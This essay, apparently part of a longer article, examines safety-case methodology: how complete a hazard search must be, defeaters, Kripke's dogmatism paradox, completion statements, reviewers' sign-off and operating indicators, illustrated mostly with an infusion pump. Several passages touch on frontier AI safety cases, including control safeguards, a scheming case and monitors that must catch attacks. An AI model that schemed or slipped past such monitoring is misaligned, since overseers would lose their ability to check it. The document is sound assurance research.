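Credibility causes a further problem, because people judge a doubt's credibility by its content and so can't judge a doubt that nobody has stated. McGeorge and Glomsrud discuss an example from Koopman and Widen, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. This hazard is obviously credible once somebody describes it, but a team that listed only the ways a robotaxi could hurt its passengers or other people on the road would leave it out.

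One answer is to name the judges in advance, as the reviewer did when she chose a nurse, a pharmacist and an engineer. She then has to predict whether anyone will raise a doubt that these three would take seriously and that would change her decision, but she doesn't have to rate unstated doubts herself.

Past cases can help her make that prediction. Suppose people raised 40 new doubts after similar cases were finished, and 2 were credible and serious enough to change the decision. Any one late doubt then has about a 5% chance of mattering. But if ten arrive in the pump's first year, and they are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one matters.

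The prediction is also only about what the judges would say, and they might be wrong. McGeorge and Glomsrud recount that the first known steamboat boiler explosion was in 1816, and that by 1848 there had been 233 explosions and 2,562 deaths. Engineers took almost a century from the first explosion to understand the causes. A panel of experts in 1830 might well have rejected the correct explanation as far-fetched. Choosing judges in advance makes the word "credible" usable, but their judgments are still limited by what their profession knows.

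### Nuisance objections and the dogmatism paradox

Rushby expects nuisance objections to become easier to dismiss as a case nears completion. This sounds sensible, but it resembles a well-known argument for ignoring all contrary evidence. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented this dogmatism paradox in a lecture in the early 1970s, and Gilbert Harman published it, with a solution, in his 1973 book *Thought*. Applied to the pump, the argument is:

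1. The team knows that the pump is safe.
2. If the pump is safe, any evidence that it is unsafe is misleading.
3. So the team knows that any evidence that the pump is unsafe is misleading.
4. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So the team should disregard any evidence that the pump is unsafe.

Each step looks plausible, but the conclusion is absurd. Harman's solution is that new evidence can take away knowledge. Before the team sees twelve reports of over-infusion, it may know that any such reports would be misleading. Once it has read them, it may no longer know that the pump is safe, and then it can't use that knowledge to dismiss the reports.

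Kripke also considered people who decide in advance to avoid contrary evidence so that it cannot change their minds. Harman's solution does not help much here, because a report they never read cannot make them lose knowledge. This version is uncomfortably close to a stopping rule, under which a team stops looking once it is sure of its case. But a sensible team stops because more searching would probably take more effort than it is worth, so it would still read a report that a pharmacist sent it, whereas a dogmatic team would ignore the report because it assumes that any contrary evidence is wrong.

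Rushby's rule for dismissing objections is not dogmatic, because it requires the team to have a reason already on record, or a similar one, and not just confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues make a related point about logic. If the team answers the defeater "not A" with a second defeater, "not not A", it has only repeated A, and "we have achieved nothing". Suppose the pharmacist reports that a certain drug forms crystals in the tubing. Replying that the hazard analysis was complete only repeats the claim she is disputing, whereas reporting that the team ran the drug through the tubing for three days and no crystals formed answers her.

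The weak point in Rushby's rule is the word "similar". Suppose the file already explains that kinked tubing is not dangerous because a pressure sensor detects any blockage. The team could dismiss the crystals as another blockage. But crystals might break off and enter the patient's bloodstream, which a pressure sensor would not detect. As the file grows, it also becomes easier to find an old entry that looks similar enough. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the recorded reason would still hold if the new objection were true.

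Confidence can legitimately affect how the team treats an objection, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the team is 99% sure, with good reason, that it has missed no serious hazard. A vague complaint that is equally likely whether or not the team has missed one should leave the chance at 1%, so the team can ignore it. If the pharmacist's report is fifty times as likely when the team has missed a hazard as when it hasn't, the chance rises to about 34%, and the team has to investigate.

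*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters of an AI safety case, some of them still open, and warns readers not to treat their presence as evidence that the case will fail. One open defeater, rated moderate, is that the human results used for comparison are noisy, and that the comparison reverses on two of five tasks. The paper gives a reason for its warning, so the warning is less dogmatic than it first looks. The case inherits an argument from DeepMind that the model lacks dangerous abilities, and adds control mechanisms and other safeguards, so many doubts that would be fatal to the inherited argument alone matter less. This is the right kind of reason, provided that the safeguards work even if the model has those abilities. Even so, an open defeater should lower confidence in the case at least a little.

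### What a team gains by adopting the criterion

Adopting the criterion lets other people prove the team wrong. Suppose the team writes that no credible doubt outside its file would change the decision. A single counterexample would refute this statement, but no number of unsuccessful searches could verify it. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the role of defeaters to falsification in science, where one observation can overturn a theory that thousands have supported. The manifesto notes a similar asymmetry for a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. A countercase needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer system.

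But the team's wording affects whether anyone can refute its claim. A team can easily confirm a statement about its own state of mind, but later discoveries cannot refute it. If the team had written "we cannot imagine any such doubt", the pharmacist's discovery in April would not make that statement false, because the team couldn't imagine one in March. "We are confident that none remains" would also still be a true report of how the team felt.

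The best solution is probably for the team to make the strict statement and say how confident it is. One refuted statement doesn't show that a team was wrong to be 95% confident, but a series of them can. If twenty teams each claim 95% confidence and their judgements are independent and accurate, later discoveries should refute about one of their statements. The chance of five or more being refuted is only about 1 in 400. The drawback of this check is that some of the discoveries will come from injuries.

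The criterion also lets the team leave out doubts that could not affect the decision. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, recommend the similar legal idea of materiality. If both sides in a court case accept that someone broke a contract, that fact is relevant, but nobody has to prove it. Similarly, if the hospital would buy the pump whether its display rounds up or down, the team can stop arguing about rounding. This saves work but does not solve the completeness problem, which was already only about doubts that could affect the decision.

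Rushby's criterion also puts the burden of proof on the team, which must "make the case that we have, indeed, thought of everything". A reviewer can refuse approval without naming a missing hazard if the team hasn't shown why its list should be complete. If a case passed whenever nobody had an open objection, a reviewer who couldn't think of one would have to approve it, even if she had spent a week on the pump and the team had spent two years.

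A burden of proof is useful only if somebody can meet it. After early steamboat explosions, lawmakers made owners and captains responsible for the boilers, but they didn't know how to prevent explosions, and the accident rate stayed high. If nobody understands a new technology well enough to argue that a list of its hazards is complete, the criterion can at least prevent a team from claiming that it is.

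### Should a case stay open to defeat?

Burr and Leslie, by contrast, consider it "a feature (and not a bug)" that assurance cases are defeasible. They want to extend these cases from safety to ethical goals, such as fairness. One of their examples is a decision-support tool for healthcare professionals, meant to advance health equity. They point out that a technology's social effects often become clear only after people start using it, and that stakeholders may legitimately challenge the goal or its weight. They also draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that a society in which people can place trust needs ways for them to actively check each other's claims. Burr and Leslie conclude that a case should be a living document that supports a continuing conversation.

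Assurance 2.0 has a different ideal. Bloomfield and colleagues treat defeaters as temporary, active only while people are developing or examining a case.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Burr and Leslie call an argument defeasible if new objections or evidence could in principle lead people to revise it. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that nobody can be certain of their own beliefs. The pump team could publish its case, invite anyone to challenge it, and still turn out to have missed nothing important. Inviting challenges is one of the best ways to find out whether a case is indefeasible.

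But while everyone involved with the pump agrees that it should not injure patients, people disagree about what health equity means, and their views change. A good new argument about fairness could lead a hospital to withdraw the decision tool even if nobody had learned anything new about how the tool works. As long as that debate continues, a case for the broad claim that the tool advances equity is unlikely to be indefeasible. The criterion could still apply to a narrower claim, for example that the tool's error rates for two groups of patients differ by less than two percentage points.

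Burr and Leslie are right that a case should stay open to challenge, but the hospital still needs a standard for deciding when the case is good enough to start using the tool. A team could also describe gaps it should have filled as humility about an uncertain future. Burr and Leslie partly guard against this by denying that people who deploy a system with little or no oversight can excuse serious harm as an unforeseeable risk.

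### A verdict on each version

The objections affect each wording of the criterion differently:

| Version | Can the team confirm it? | Would a serious new doubt refute it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information would change the decision | no | yes | restates the completeness problem, but is a good claim to test |
| We cannot imagine any such information | yes, too easily | no | checkable, but says little about the system |
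| There are no doubts that we do not know about | no | yes, and so would a trivial one | too strict to use |
| We are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision | yes, if the team must justify its confidence | only over many cases | checkable when there is evidence of how much such searches miss |

Only the version about confidence can work as a stopping rule, and it needs evidence from outside the argument. If a team has analysed thirty similar pumps, and a reviewer knows how often it missed something serious, she can check whether the team's confidence is reasonable. She may get the answer wrong, but the question is an ordinary one about how reliable a method is.

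She has no such record for a new kind of system analysed by a new method. Unless she can rule out whole classes of doubt in some other way, the team's confidence that it has missed nothing important depends on its belief that it searched well enough. The criterion was supposed to help the team decide whether it had searched well enough.

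## Declaring a case complete and reopening it

Suppose the pump team stops work on 1 March and writes, "We have identified and addressed all potential hazards and doubts." A hospital can do little with this sentence because it leaves unclear which version of the pump and which patients the team means, who looked for doubts, and whether "addressed" means refuted, repaired or tolerated.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, require a completed argument to have no open defeaters apart from accepted risks, but a team can meet that rule after a careless search. To claim that the search was good enough, the team has to describe it. Its completion statement might read:

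- Decision: the hospital may use this pump, with software version 2.3, on its adult wards for two years from 1 March, with the twelve drugs named in the instructions. Otherwise it will keep its present pump.
- Doubts in scope: any doubt or pair of doubts about harm to patients that an outside nurse, pharmacist and biomedical engineer would give at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of being true. We left out deliberate tampering.
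- Search: five of our engineers and a ward nurse spent six months on the hazard analysis, and an independent reviewer challenged each reasoning step. Two other nurses and an engineer from another company then searched for two more weeks. They had the pump, the hazard log and the test records, but not the motor supplier's source code.
- Doubts found: 61. We refuted 46, changed the pump or the argument to deal with 11, and accepted 4. The file gives our reasons for each.
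- Claim: no credible doubt missing from the file would change the decision. We are about 97% confident of this.
- Grounds: our usual process missed a serious hazard in 2 of our last 30 pumps. In a trial on older pumps, the outside group found half of the serious hazards we had missed. On this pump it found none. We assume that hospitals reported the failures of those 30 pumps, and that this pump is no harder to analyse.

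The 97% follows from the grounds. Of 30 such pumps, 28 would have no serious hazard left to find, and the outside group would overlook the hazard in one of the other two. So about one in 29 of the pumps it passed, or 3.4%, would still have a serious hazard that nobody had found.

Anyone who doubts the result can now dispute a particular entry. A reviewer might think the trial too small to support the figure of one half, or pay someone to inspect the motor code. With only the bare assertion, she would not know what to dispute or check. The bare assertion also seems to cover everything, including a thirteenth drug that the hospital adds in April, which the longer statement plainly excludes.

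The team also needs to estimate the chance that each of the four accepted doubts is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby show that the chance that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the chances of three kinds of residual doubt: that a step is not really deductive, that the evidence is misleading, and that a valid step does not apply to this system. If each of the four doubts has a 0.2% chance, together they add at most 0.8% to the chance that the top claim is false. This limit holds only if the team has identified every residual doubt, so the team still needs the estimate of what the search missed.

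A detailed statement can still mislead. *Defeater Cards* warns of "defeater hacking", in which people omit, misclassify or selectively include doubts to make a case look robust. A team could also narrow the conditions until hardly anything could refute its claim, for example by assuming that nurses never mistype. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, similarly lets whoever writes the case define "safe". The hospital should therefore check that it can keep to the conditions before it relies on the statement.

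### What the assessor signs

The reviewer writes a separate sentencing statement explaining why she trusts the team's result. She reviews the case rather than rebuilding it, though Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors may commission independent analyses that produce new evidence and even change the case.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's suggested format, the assessor first judges that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. The third option might well have suited the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case, who could not establish what decision the case supported.

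She then gives her reasons under headings. She should understand the decision and what is at stake, understand the system, and find a clear line of reasoning from evidence to claim. She should also judge whether the evidence is sufficient, actively explore doubts, identify evidence that could disprove the case, and deal with biases and fallacies.

Most of the suggested headings begin with words like "I understand" or "I have", so a careless assessor could complete the form just by agreeing with it. It would be better to write something checkable under each heading. Under "I have actively explored doubts", for instance, the assessor could write that for each step she tried to describe an unsafe pump that satisfied the premises, that she found the bouncing key this way, and that she watched the technician repeat the test after the repair.

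Assessors also look for different things. An auditor may want to know whether the team followed the required process, while a technical evaluator wants to know how the pump works. Bloomfield and Rushby propose separate summaries for these readers, called metacases (cases about the case). A hospital needs to know which kind of review it is getting, because an auditor's signature may show only that the team did a hazard analysis, not that the analysis was good.

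The heading about disproof is the most useful one after the pump goes into service. If the reviewer writes on 1 March that one overdose from an unlisted cause would refute the completeness sideclaim, nobody can later decide that such an overdose doesn't count.

### Was the declaration wrong?

In April, the pharmacist reports that a drug forms crystals in the tubing. If the drug is one of the twelve, the doubt applied on 1 March, and the team's claim was false, because the hospital would at least have excluded that drug had it known. But if the hospital added the drug in April, the team's claim may still be true because it never covered this use, and the hospital has a new decision to make. The same applies if the drug was always on the list but the supplier has since switched to a different plastic.

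Whether a doubt counts against the original declaration depends on whether it already applied to the version and use described in the statement. A serious fault in keypad keys that wear out after eighteen months would count against it, even though the wear looks like a change in the system. The statement covers two years, and the team knew that keys wear.

*Defeater Cards* works through the example of a drone that combines readings from several sensors to avoid other aircraft. In glare or partial cloud the sensors can disagree, and the drone then switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. Testing after the certification prototype revealed this existing problem in 15 of 100 missions. The argument had assumed that sensor noise is the same in all environments, so declaring the case complete for such weather would have been wrong from the start.

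The kind of doubt matters because a missed hazard is also evidence about how well the team searched. If the crystals were there all along, the team's record worsens from 2 misses in 30 pumps to 3 in 31, and the chance of a missed hazard, calculated as before, rises from 3.4% to 5.1%. Confidence in any other case that the team declared complete on the same grounds then falls just short of the 95% the reviewer required, so that case needs another look too. A hazard created by a new plastic has no such effect, though somebody should ask why the change of plastic went ahead without a review.

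A declaration that proves wrong may still have been reasonable when it was made. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a requirement that helps to distinguish wrong decisions from unreasonable ones. When the company has put certain higher-risk AI models into internal use between its regular risk reports, the next report must explain how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since.

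Reopening a case does not always mean withdrawing the system. The pharmacist's sample might have been contaminated, just as the twelve reports of over-infusion came from an older pump. While the team investigates, the top claim is unsupported and the hospital needs a temporary decision. Suspending one drug for a week does little harm if there is a substitute, but removing every pump could harm more patients than it protects.

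### Tying operating data to claims

Hospitals will collect data on the pump even if nobody plans how to use the data. The data can test the case only if somebody has linked them to the case's claims. The UL 4600 standard requires such links in the form of safety performance indicators.

The blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity and a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim has failed. A self-driving car's cornering smoothness may matter to passengers, but it is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the case depends on it.

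The threshold has to allow for bad luck. In the post's example, a developer plans for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, so a single incident may be the one it expected. For the pump, the claim might be that no more than one infusion in a million starts at a rate the nurse did not intend. Over two million infusions, hospitals should then see about two such errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of six or more is under 2%, so six would be a reasonable threshold.

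A single serious error refutes the completeness sideclaim if its cause is not on the list, even if the total number of errors is well within budget. Someone therefore has to find the cause of each serious incident as well as count it.

Waiting for patients to suffer overdoses is also a poor way to test a claim about overdoses. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which record harm and other past events, from leading indicators, which give warning. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. A leading indicator for the pump could be how often nurses correct the rate within ten seconds of entering it.

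The set of indicators can also be incomplete, because a hazard that nobody thought of has no claim in the case and so no indicator. Such a hazard can show up only in a broad measure, such as all unexplained injuries to patients on the pump. Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a claim can fail while its indicator stays within the threshold, and that a large case has too many claims to monitor them all.

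Their remedy is to monitor the indicators. One check looks for losses that occurred without any warning from the indicators on lower-level claims. Another looks for a violation that recurs before anyone has finished analysing the previous occurrence, which suggests that the people responsible can't keep up. Both checks are sensible, but the first works only after a loss, and Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated either.

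### Cases for systems that keep changing

An AI model, its safeguards and its users may all change within months. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for advanced AI that are built around a single deployment decision, and favors the practice in older safety engineering, where the case shows that developers made careful decisions throughout the system's life. The criticism is fair, but a completion statement still has to name one decision and one version, or nobody could tell what would refute it. Developers can maintain the case for as long as the system exists and add a new statement for each important decision.

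Some claims about AI systems are easy to connect to operating data. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* discusses the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. For illustration, it treats the remaining doubt as minor and only about how quickly monitoring detects an attack. Incident records can test detection speed, since an attack that took three days to detect would refute the claim. But an attack that nobody detected leaves no record, so the developer would also need to stage attacks and count how many its monitors miss.

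Plans for updating AI cases are often vague about when an update is due. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider saying it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and comments that the provider could specify what would make an update necessary. If the provider doesn't set a threshold in advance, it can see bad results before deciding whether they matter.

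Anthropic is more specific, promising a risk report every three to six months that covers its models as they stood on a stated date no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. These requirements would cover most important new models. However, a discovery that undermines the analysis of a model already on public release would not require an extra analysis and could wait for the next regular report.

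After a change, someone has to decide how much of the old case still applies. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, calls this assurance renewal. It finds little direct evidence that continuously updated systems can be re-certified automatically, so people still have to trace what each change affects. New keypad software for the pump would require new keypad tests, but the air detector's bubble tests would remain valid unless the detector and the keypad share a processor.

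### What should reopen the case

The pump team and the reviewer can agree on most of the triggers before they sign:

| Trigger | Example | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| An incident has an unlisted cause | a listed drug forms crystals | the hazard list, the search and other cases that relied on the same search |
| An indicator crosses its threshold | six unintended rates in two million infusions | the claim it tests and every claim above it |
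| The system changes | new keypad software | every claim whose evidence came from the old version |
| The use changes | a thirteenth drug, or a children's ward | the conditions of use and the hazard list |
| An assumption behind the completeness claim fails | an audit finds that hospitals under-reported earlier failures | the team's confidence that it missed nothing |
| The alternatives change | the old pump gets a better air detector | the decision, though the safety claims may still stand |
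| The statement expires | two years have passed | the whole case, with the operating data added |

An early expiry date makes the first declaration easier to support. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a new type of aircraft initially needs only enough assurance for its first few months and first few aeroplanes, not for its whole working life. Experience with those aeroplanes then helps to justify wider use. The pump could likewise start on two wards for three months. This works only if somebody reviews the data at the end of that period and the hospital is prepared to stop using the pump.

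No list of triggers will be complete either. *Defeater Cards* criticizes existing methods of continuous assurance for depending on triggers specified in advance. When a nurse notices cloudy tubing, no threshold has been crossed, and she may not know that the pump has a safety case. The hospital needs to give her a contact who has the authority to reopen the case, and that person should probably not be responsible for the manufacturer's sales.
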